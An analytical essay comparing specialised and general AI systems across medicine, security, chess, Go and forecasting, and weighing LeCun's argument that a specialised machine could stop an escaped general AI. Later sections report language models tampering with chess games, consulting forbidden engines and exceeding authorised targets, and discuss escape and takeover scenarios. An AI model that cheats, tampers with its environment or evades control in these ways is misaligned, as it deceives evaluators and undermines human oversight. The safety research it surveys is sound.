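Many doctors use OpenEvidence, which the journalist Simon Spichak describes as a large language model trained on medical literature. In December 2025 Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported that general chatbots did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate, an established medical reference service with an AI assistant. The study later appeared in Nature Medicine. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores:

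| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Realistic healthcare conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also led on a third set, made up of real questions from physicians. According to the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought the first version of the study had fundamental design flaws and couldn't support its conclusions. The reviewer accepted that the basic observation, that leading general models score highly on standard tests, might be right.

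In June 2026, however, a specialised system outperformed general ones. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. For accuracy, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

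OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and agreed the plan with it. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and just over 1% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who had no account with it, but by a smaller margin.

In both studies, the real questions came from a service on the winning side, which was an organisation's ChatGPT service in the earlier study and OpenEvidence in the later one. This could have favoured the winners, because people may well send different kinds of questions to each service. It can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed about HealthBench, the collection behind the "realistic healthcare conversations" in the table. Feng and colleagues still found OpenEvidence 14.1 points ahead on accuracy there. The scoring could explain some of this disagreement, since HealthBench normally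 marks an answer against a list of points it should contain, whereas the physicians in their study chose the better of two answers. Newer versions of the systems could also have made a difference.

OpenEvidence is a language model that its developers adapted to medicine, so even a clear win for it would be weak evidence about systems that were narrow from the start. Careful instructions can sometimes have the same effect as adaptation. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an earlier method called Medprompt, which gave a general model well-chosen examples and combined several of its answers. The model matched or exceeded specially tuned ones on standard tests without any medical tuning. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few medical instructions, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

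The advantages of specialising are easier to see in small models with a limited job. MedGemma, a moderately sized model with medical training, averaged 78.5% on psychiatric tasks in *PsychiatryBench*, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was particularly good at classifying specific disorders. But it scored about 82% on management plans and about 88% on sequences of related questions, well below the best general models, which scored about 96%.

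In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model called MacBERT sorted patients' messages better than a general language model with about 70 times as many parameters. The researchers had trained MacBERT on the hospital's own messages and given the larger model no examples. They acknowledged that the comparison was lopsided, but a hospital with similar records could give a small model the same advantage. The task depended largely on the hospital's own rules for sorting requests, which a model is unlikely to learn from general text.

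### Finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find software flaws and write working attacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to a group of companies and other organisations. Fort soon argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of Mythos's analysis. His company, AISLE, sells a specialised system for finding flaws.

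*Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* reports that all eight models AISLE tested detected the best-known flaw from Anthropic's announcement. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the models had a much easier job than Mythos because they also received descriptions of the flaw to look for.

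False alarms are another problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models had recognised the flaw in all 18 tests where it was present, but had also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 tests where it was absent. At that rate, a model checking a program with 1,000 sections, only one of them flawed, would find the flaw but also raise about 666 false alarms, which somebody would have to check.

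Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* set a more realistic task by giving models a whole file to search. On an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, none of the five models tested gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, pointing to the right part of the code every time but naming it as the main problem only once. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did no better, though Semgrep did not test Mythos.

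None of these tests compares a narrow system with a general one, because the small models are also general, just with fewer parameters. AISLE's product is a better example of specialisation, since it builds security expertise into the software around its models. AISLE claims that a University of California, Berkeley project ranks it first in three of eight categories for finding previously unknown flaws, ahead of every leading AI laboratory. Those rankings count publicly credited discoveries, and a company that spends all its time looking for flaws would probably accumulate more of them. The rankings don't show which system would find more flaws for the same money.

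### Chess and Go

Language models have played surprisingly bad chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested several reasoning models against a chess engine, a program that only plays chess, set to reduced strength. The best model, o3 on its low setting, reached an Elo rating of about 758. Strong human players are above 2000, and Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is above 3500 on the rating lists for engines. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score 10 points for each point the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by 10.

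The best recent result for a language model looks much closer. Over 20 games in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. But it chose its moves from a list that Stockfish had helped to prepare, so it didn't have to find legal moves unaided. It still had to choose well, and several other models did badly even against a Stockfish limited to 1320. If we generously credit Gemini with 2200, it is about 1,300 rating points below full-strength Stockfish, and the formula predicts that it would score one point for roughly every 1,800 that Stockfish scores. This is only a rough guide, because ratings from different groups of players aren't strictly comparable.

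Without such a list, language models often lose track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), which described the ChessBench test in July 2026, put them barely at novice level and noted that they still attempted illegal moves. Specialised Go programs are far stronger than the best people, although some adversarial policies can beat them. There seems to be no published match in which a language model came close to matching a specialised Go program.

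The design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess well. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), researchers trained a model from the Llama family, normally used for text, on chess games. It reached an estimated rating of 2630, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), tuning a small model for chess also helped it approach the performance of much larger ones.

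DeepMind's AlphaZero and the chess program it beat in 2017, Stockfish, were both narrow systems, although people sometimes cite the match as a general system beating a specialised one. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. It had learned chess by playing against itself, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reports that this took only four hours, on a very large number of chips. Its learning method was more general than Stockfish's, and DeepMind also used it for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate system for each game, and the chess system could not play Go. The match supports the bitter lesson about hand-built knowledge, but it isn't evidence about whether a broad system can beat a narrow one. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network of their own.

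### Protein structure and weather forecasting

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by comparing its amino acid sequence with similar sequences from other species. DeepMind trained it on structures that biologists had measured in laboratories over several decades. In a blind test in 2020, the second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other entries, which were also protein programs. Nobody appears to have published a serious comparison of AlphaFold with an unaided chatbot, but biologists have shown no sign of switching to chatbots for this work.

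In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast weather model was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while the conventional forecast took much longer on a supercomputer. Because both systems were specialised, the result shows that learning from past weather can beat explicit physical equations, but not how well a general model trained on the same records would do.

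These fields share two features with chess that programming contests and olympiads lack. The inputs and outputs are board positions, coordinates or numbers on a global grid, which a language model can only handle awkwardly as text. The same calculation also recurs in almost the same form, so a designer can build the program around it and make each step need very little computation. A chess engine can examine millions of positions per second, while a language model that writes out its reasoning might produce a few dozen words in that time. Olympiad problems and their solutions, by contrast, are text, and each problem needs a new idea.

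Easy simulation helps specialists but doesn't guarantee them a lead. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself millions of times. Programs are also easy to run and test, though, and general models have benefited fully from that. The important difference may be whether a single fixed procedure works for every case. If it does, breadth adds little. Time limits then widen the specialist's lead in tasks such as weather forecasting, where a late result is useless.

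### What makes a comparison fair?

Almost none of these comparisons gave both systems equal resources, as LeCun's claim requires. In chess, the specialist wins with far less computing power, because Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop while a leading language model needs a data centre. In programming, the tuned Nemotron system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips during two five-hour sessions, or at most 7,600 chip-hours. Ficek and colleagues warn that it had the same time as the human contestants but not the same resources. They also compressed the model to fit the time limit, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points.

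A buyer usually cares about the price of a correct result. If each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k* and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, a correct result costs (*c* + *k*)/*p* on average. Suppose a small specialist costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a large general model costs 10 cents and succeeds 90%. If checking is free, a correct result costs 5 cents from the specialist and about 11 from the general model. If checking costs 5 cents, it costs 30 cents from the specialist and about 17 from the general model. The cheap specialist is therefore most attractive where a computer can check the answers, and becomes much less so where an expert has to check them, as with a long list of suspected software flaws.

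The rules about tools can matter even more. In Kaggle's August 2025 chess contest, which o3 won, the language models played from text alone. Chessdom reports that they had no tools and that nothing checked whether their moves were legal. This is a sensible way to test what a model can work out by itself, but the results are a poor guide to how well the same model would play if it could use a computer.

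### General systems can use specialised ones

The chess engine Stockfish is free, and a general model that can run programs could pass it each position and play the move it recommends. The combined system would play about as well as Stockfish and could still write essays and book flights. Even a partial combination helps a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model, combined with a search through possible moves, reached grandmaster strength while examining about as many positions as a human player would.

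A general model can also build its own specialist, as one did during the heuristic division of the 2026 AtCoder finals. Contestants there write a program that finds the best solution it can to an open-ended problem, often one for which nobody knows the perfect answer. The program is usually useless for anything else. OpenAI's system, a general model, won easily even though the organisers had chosen a problem that they thought would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten OpenAI's model the year before, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

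In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, when o3 couldn't easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slower, simpler one and compared their outputs on small examples. It developed this check during training, whereas engineers had built o1-ioi's checking procedure by hand.

So a narrow program can remain the best at its task without its owner having any advantage over the owner of a general system. This works only if the general system can get the specialist, afford it and use it in time:

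- **Access.** DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public, so no general model could call it. A company can also keep its specialised tool or the data behind it private.
- **Building.** The AtCoder problem came with a full statement of the rules, and a program could test its solutions at once. A model can't write a new AlphaFold from a description of the task. It would need the laboratory measurements and enough computing power for the training.
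- **Speed.** A chess game with one minute per player leaves little time for a language model to think before each call to an engine. On the 2025 olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 produced about 86,000 tokens per solution on average.
- **Cost.** If a hospital needs to sort a million messages, it may be cheaper to send them all directly to a small classifier than to pay a large model to read each one and then call the classifier.

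The general system also has to identify when it needs a tool, choose a suitable one and detect when the output is wrong. This adds little difficulty when someone wants a good chess move, but it could add much more when the task is unfamiliar or the tool fails in ways that are hard to spot.

The table below lists the leader in each field as of late 2026. Where the best evidence is older or indirect, the margin and date come from that evidence.

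| Field | Leader | Margin | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, IOI 2024 problems | General (o3 over o1-ioi) | 395.64 points to 213 | February 2025 |
| Programming, IOI 2025 problems, one attempt | General (GLM-5.2 over tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra) | 66.0% to 59.4% | September 2026 |
| Programming, IOI 2026 problems | Tuned general model has the best published score | 535.4 points, with no general model under the same procedure | August 2026 |
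| Olympiad mathematics | General, though some models may be tuned | 42 points, against 28 for specialised systems on the 2024 problems | July 2026 |
| Medical licensing questions | General (Gemini over OpenEvidence) | 97.4% to 89.6% | 2026 |
| Physicians' own questions | Disputed | OpenEvidence +24.7 points on accuracy in one study, behind in another | June 2026 |
| Finding software flaws | Unclear | No like-for-like score | April 2026 |
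| Chess | Specialised engines | Very roughly 1,300 Elo points or more | May 2026 |
| Go | Specialised programs | No published match against a strong general model | – |
| Protein structure | Specialised (AlphaFold) | No direct contest, 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test | 2020 |
| Weather forecasting | Specialised (GraphCast and similar models) | No direct contest, ahead of a physics-based forecast on about 90% of measures | 2023 |

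## Would a specialised attacker defeat a general system?

A specialised attacker might defeat a general system, but LeCun's 2019 claim that it would do so "every time" is probably too strong. His main premises are that the two systems have equal resources and that the general one is distracted, and neither is safe to assume. The best experimental evidence on his side comes from Go, where an attacker trained against one superhuman program beat it in 97% of games, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. But the program never changed while the attacker practised against it, and neither side could do anything except place stones or pass.

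### A simple contest

The crude model of LeCun's 2016 post, which compared *a*/*b* with *d*, left no room for luck. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. The attacker's chance is then

*p* = *eA*/(*eA* + *dB*),

where *A* is the attacker's resources, *e* is its efficiency relative to the defender's, *B* is the general system's resources and *d* is the share of them that it spends on defence. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

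| Situation | Attacker's effective effort | Defender's effective effort | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 100 units, and the general system spends 60 on defence | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| Specialisation also doubles the attacker's efficiency | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| The general system also has five times the resources | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| The general system also drops everything else to defend itself | 200 | 500 | 29% |

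Now suppose that, instead of meeting the attacker on a single front, the general system can choose among ten, such as software, money or persuasion, and the attacker is effective on only three of them. If the general system chooses at random and always wins on the other seven, the attacker's chance of winning falls from 77% to 23%. If the general system knows which three to avoid, the attacker has almost no chance. If the attacker chooses the front, its chance returns to 77%. Which side chooses the front can therefore matter more than doubling the attacker's efficiency.

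Neither side is certain to win in this model. To have a 99% chance against 60 units of defence, the attacker would need 5,940 units of effective effort, or about 59 times the defender's efficiency with equal resources. In some contests, a moderate lead matters more. If we square both efforts before comparing them, the attacker's 77% rises to 92%, but its 40% falls to 31%. LeCun's confidence would make sense if the attacker had a clear lead and the side with the lead reliably won. He didn't show that either condition holds.

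### Are the premises true?

LeCun assumed equal resources when he argued in the debate that people who can build a dangerous superintelligent machine can also build a second one to disable it. They probably could, but somebody would have to pay for the second machine in advance and keep a huge amount of computing power ready for an emergency that might never come. A general system that could earn or steal money might also keep adding to its resources while its opponents were still building their machine.

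The imbalance could also favour the attacker, and the result depends heavily on how soon people act. If they noticed the danger early, they would still control most of the world's computers and could give the attacker five times as much computing power as the general system had. If the attacker were also twice as efficient, its chance of winning on a front where it is effective would be 94%, or 91% if the general system put everything into defence.

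LeCun thought that physics would help too. In Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he argues that heat limits how much computing fits into a given space, while energy and the speed of light limit communication, so a smarter machine would be larger, use more power and be easier to attack physically. This is a fair point against the idea of an all-powerful AI in a small box. But an attacker with equal resources would be just as large and as easy to attack, and cutting off a data centre's electricity doesn't take a specialised AI. A general system with copies in many places would also be harder to hit than one in a single building.

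The assumption that the general system would divide its effort is even weaker, because it could postpone its other aims. The attacker's chance in the first two rows of the table would then fall from 62.5% to 50% and from 77% to 67%. The general system would have to notice the attack in time, and a permanent threat would force it to keep neglecting its other plans. People might count that as a partial success, but a general attacker could achieve it too by posing the same threat.

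If the general system has an even chance of disabling the attacker before the attack is ready, the attacker's 77% chance of success falls to 38%. Five independent attempts at 23% each would give the attacker a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are independent only if the general system learns nothing from the failures, and it may learn exactly what to guard against.

### The virus analogy

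When another participant doubted that anyone could predict the behaviour of a machine far more advanced than all of humanity, LeCun replied that a virus can't come close to predicting its victim's behaviour either. According to Parlons Futur, he thought a purpose-built second machine would "almost certainly succeed" for the same reason that a virus can kill.

An attacker doesn't have to understand its target's plans. A virus makes a cell's own machinery produce copies of it, and a person can't stop this just by thinking. Similarly, a flaw in an operating system may let an attacker shut down any program running on it, including one much more intelligent than the attacker.

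However, viruses have evolved alongside their hosts for a very long time. The ones that infect people descend from viruses that already infected people or other animals with similar cells. A machine built to destroy a new kind of AI would have no such ancestors. Its designers would have to find a weakness themselves, possibly without having seen the target in action.

The analogy also leaves out the viruses that fail. Most kinds can't infect human cells at all, and the immune system clears most infections by those that can. The deadly exceptions show that a simple attacker can sometimes kill a complex victim, but they don't show how often a particular attacker would defeat a particular target, which is what LeCun needed to know.

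Finally, nobody designed the virus to kill its host. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing the host can hinder this. Natural selection also works through an enormous number of trials, most of which fail, whereas LeCun's engineers might get only one or two.

Australia came closer to his proposal in 1950, when it released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first the virus killed nearly all the rabbits it infected, but milder strains soon spread and the surviving rabbits became more resistant. The rabbits adapted without understanding the virus. People can also study a virus and develop a defence, such as the vaccine they used to eradicate smallpox. A general AI system could presumably study its attacker too, if it survived long enough.

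If the analogy works at all, it supports a stronger claim than the one LeCun made in 2019, because a virus doesn't have resources similar to its victim's. An attacker with far fewer resources than the general system might defeat it by finding the right weakness.

### A weak Go program that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built an attacker of this kind. Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker was an adversarial policy, meaning a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses, not to play well in general. KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained the attacker differently:

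1. It started with a random neural network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers replaced its opponent with a later version of KataGo or allowed KataGo to search more deeply.

The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

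The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

They trained another attacker against this repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

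This attacker also beat the original KataGo, without the added rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million steps would take more than an hour per move on high-end home equipment. Yet the attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that human amateurs beat it.

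In the contest model, a 97.3% win rate means the attacker had 36 times KataGo's effective effort. It used only 14% as much training compute, so each unit was about 250 times as effective, far more than the doubled efficiency in the table. This strongly supports LeCun's idea that a machine with a single target can beat a much more capable one, and the attacker did so without equal resources.

But the contest model gives each player a single level of strength, as chess ratings do. No set of levels fits these results, because KataGo beats amateurs, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker was extremely efficient only against KataGo and programs with the same weakness. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

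A narrow system found the weakness, but a human, with general intelligence, was better at using it against other programs. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the trick against several more programs.

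KataGo is a narrow system too, so these matches didn't test an attack on a general system. They show that a program built to beat one opponent can defeat a much better all-round player when both can only play Go.

### Can the target defend itself?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A later version won all 50 games against the original attacker while using only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training. Using a slightly different form of the ring attack, it won 47% of games against that version of KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

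Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined newer versions of KataGo that had practised on more of these positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the problem. They trained new attackers against each defence:

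| Defence | New attack | Target's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions, December 2023 version | A new trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by an attacker new to the process | 512 | 81% |
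| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new trick, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker's training used only 6% as much computing as its target's. The figure was 26% for the final-round attacker and less than 5% for the attacker new to the process.

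The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, and with more time to search it nearly stopped the new one. But it kept losing to small variations of the ring attack even after a lot of practice, whereas people can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that attackers have the advantage in Go. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing compared with creating one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them. The attackers did well largely because each new one could train against a finished defence, which then couldn't respond. If both sides kept learning during the conflict, the side that needed less computing to respond might have the advantage. Tseng and colleagues suggested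 studying defenders that update while an opponent is still looking for a weakness, but didn't test any.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later tested the ring attack against hybrids of KataGo's type of network and a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a trained system makes mistakes, without first training an attacker. This could help attackers find targets with less effort, but it could help defenders at least as much, because the effort of finding new attacks limited the nine-round defence.

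### Fixed rules and a frozen opponent

The rules of Go limited KataGo to a known set of moves against its attackers. It couldn't refuse to play, ask somebody for advice or interfere with an attacker's computer. The attackers' training therefore covered every kind of response they would face, which no training could do for a conflict over computers, money and people.

The attackers could also train for as long as the researchers were willing to pay, against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A deployed language model usually has fixed parameters too, and its developers keep copies, so they could train an attacker against a copy before anything went wrong. That would give LeCun's machine an advantage over one built in a hurry after an escape.

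The advantage would last only as long as the copy resembled the target. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, and that their attack on the latest version didn't work well against the early one. An escaped general system might train itself further, keep notes on earlier attacks or run inside different software. The attacker might then have to learn again during the conflict, without a copy to practise on.

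### Leaving the game

In early 2025, the research organisation Palisade Research had seven language models play chess against Stockfish. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of just playing it. Time, which published the findings first, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 had done this without any suggestion from the researchers, while two older models had needed prompting. TechSpot gives the rates for o1-preview and R1:

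| Model | How often it tried to tamper with the game |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% of games |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of games |
| GPT-4o | Only after prompting |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only after prompting |

Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* gives matching figures. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that only o1-preview won by breaking the rules, in 6% of games. If that figure and the attempt rate refer to the same set of games, about one attempt in six succeeded.

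Even 6% is far more than o1-preview could have expected from honest play against a full-strength engine. Specialised training still gives a large advantage within the rules of chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model trained for chess that was rated more than 450 points above the general model Gemini and more than 600 above Sol, with expected win rates of about 95% and 97%. But a better chess engine would have been no safer from tampering in Palisade's study, because Stockfish was only good at choosing moves.

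This is the clearest example of a general system avoiding a specialised system's strengths, but the conditions made it very easy. Stockfish wasn't built to disable the language models or to protect itself, and the researchers had given the models access to more than the chessboard. A designer who expected a general system to cheat could block the obvious routes. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers didn't think cheating at chess meant machines would take over the world, but they did think it showed that making AI agents safe and trustworthy remained an unsolved problem.

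The instructions had a large effect on cheating in a later chess test. Goodhart Labs asked models to demonstrate their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model could do by its own play, and a model counted as cheating if it got help from a chess engine. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, then changed one sentence to ask about the models' chess ability "with other players". Over 20 games per version, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%. The original wording may have led some models to think outside help was acceptable. Palisade's task, to win against a powerful chess engine, may have had a similar effect.

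Phan and colleagues also ran chess and Go games in which models started from a favourable position against another model and could get forbidden help from an engine. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in these games, while GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of them and Grok 4.7 in all of them. When the researchers told the models to do their own work, Astra stopped cheating at chess, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 73% of games. Consulting an engine is a much smaller step than disabling an opponent, so these rates don't measure how well a model would do in a fight.

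Developers seem able to reduce this behaviour. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging for ordinary use but less relevant to LeCun's scenario, where the general system is already out of control. The specialised attacker would have to be ready for everything the general system could do, including things a well-behaved model would not do.

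### Protector robots

The attacker might also be dangerous to have around. Zador's "protector robots" would have only one goal, to prevent other robots from killing people, but they would be at least as well armed as the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example. Zador's main point was that they would make the coffee robot less likely to attack people, because an attack would be riskier. They wouldn't have to win every time, since even a 23% chance of destruction might deter a machine that had little to gain from a fight.

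Deterrence could also give the coffee robot a reason to strike first. Russell argued that the robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, and it would have the same reason to stop a protector robot. He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying".

Bengio took Russell to mean that people could end up worse off with the defensive robots, because these would carry weapons and might also have misaligned goals. For instance, a machine whose only goal is to prevent robots from killing people might shut down a hospital's robots after a single accident. People can still get a single goal wrong, even though it is shorter to write down.

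The danger a protector poses can cancel out its benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the protector would stop it 77% of the time. The protector then prevents a disaster in 1.54% of cases. If its own chance of causing an equally bad disaster is higher than that, people would be safer without it. If the protector would succeed only 23% of the time, the limit falls to 0.46%. Somebody would have to know that the protector's own risk was below the limit before arming it.

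LeCun replied that these systems would be police with jurisdiction over AI only. When Bengio worried about AI that could defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set them. He compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake examples, such as images, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that the judging networks tend to be biased, and that training a network against a fixed judge doesn't work. Similarly, the attacker trained against a fixed version of KataGo learned to exploit its mistakes without learning to play Go well.

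Letting the machine act only against other AI systems would be safer than letting it use force against people, but somebody would have to enforce that limit on a machine built to defeat a very capable opponent. Bengio also worried about the people in charge, since a single person might release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. Even if the machine only ever attacked AI systems, its owner could use it against a competitor's products or the systems that run a country's power grid.

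## Does pursuing a single goal, as the paperclip maximiser does, give an advantage?

A single goal helps an agent compete only if other agents spend resources on things that don't help them compete. An agent with many values can often postpone that spending, so the single-minded agent's advantage may be small. The paperclip maximiser is also a poor example of a specialised system, because only its goal is narrow.

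In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip maximiser to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists every attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

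Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. By his definition, the chess computer Deep Blue fell short because it was clever only at chess. He thought that superintelligences limited to a few kinds of problem might be possible, but left them aside. The paperclip maximiser needs broad abilities, because to convert a planet into paperclips it has to mine, generate power, invent new technology and overcome opposition.

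LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a more respectable goal with the same result. A general system whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might convert all the matter it can reach into computer processors. The goal is simple to state, but pursuing it could require any skill and any amount of material.

Breadth of goal and breadth of competence therefore give four combinations:

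| | Narrow competence | Broad competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow goal** | Chess engine | Paperclip maximiser |
| **Broad goals** | Newborn baby | Adult human |

Developers rarely build machines with many aims and little ability, so the nearest fit for that cell is a newborn baby, which wants food, warmth, sleep and company but can do little except cry for them. A simple replicator such as a virus has no goals in the ordinary sense, but if we count copying itself as a goal, it belongs with the chess engine.

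LeCun's law that specialised machines beat general ones is about competence, and its natural examples are narrow systems like chess engines. People who worry about the paperclip maximiser imagine a broadly competent machine, and argue that its single goal gives it an advantage over people, or over an equally capable machine with richer values. So even if the paperclip maximiser would win, that wouldn't support LeCun's law. The attacker in LeCun's own scenario would be the same kind of machine as the paperclip maximiser if it was a general system with a single purpose.

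### Too clever to be so foolish?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the paperclip story is incoherent because it assumes that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. It also assumes that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would not understand what people meant when they asked for paperclips. Pinker regards understanding a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, along with the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals.

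He is probably right that a superintelligence would understand the request, but the paperclip maximiser doesn't misunderstand it either. It could know that its designers wanted a modest supply of paperclips, but that would change its behaviour only if it cared what they wanted. Bengio makes the same point in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that an AI that understands what people want won't necessarily do it. Bostrom later called the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

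Pinker accepts much of this. He separates intelligence from motivation to argue that a clever machine wouldn't automatically want to dominate people. But by the same reasoning, it wouldn't automatically have a sensible attitude to paperclips either.

His remaining objection is a doubt that developers would give a machine such a goal, miss the problem in testing and then let it act freely. This does seem unlikely with paperclips. It is easier to imagine with a goal that looks good, such as increasing the number of smiles, which LessWrong Wiki gives as an example of a poor stand-in for happiness. A powerful enough machine might produce the smiles by altering people's faces.

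Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind their request, which would use the ability that Pinker describes. This works only if the machine already tries to follow people's intentions. Bengio thinks that more than a decade of research offers little reassurance that developers can guarantee that it will, and he points out that companies keep finding loopholes in laws.

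### What a single goal saves

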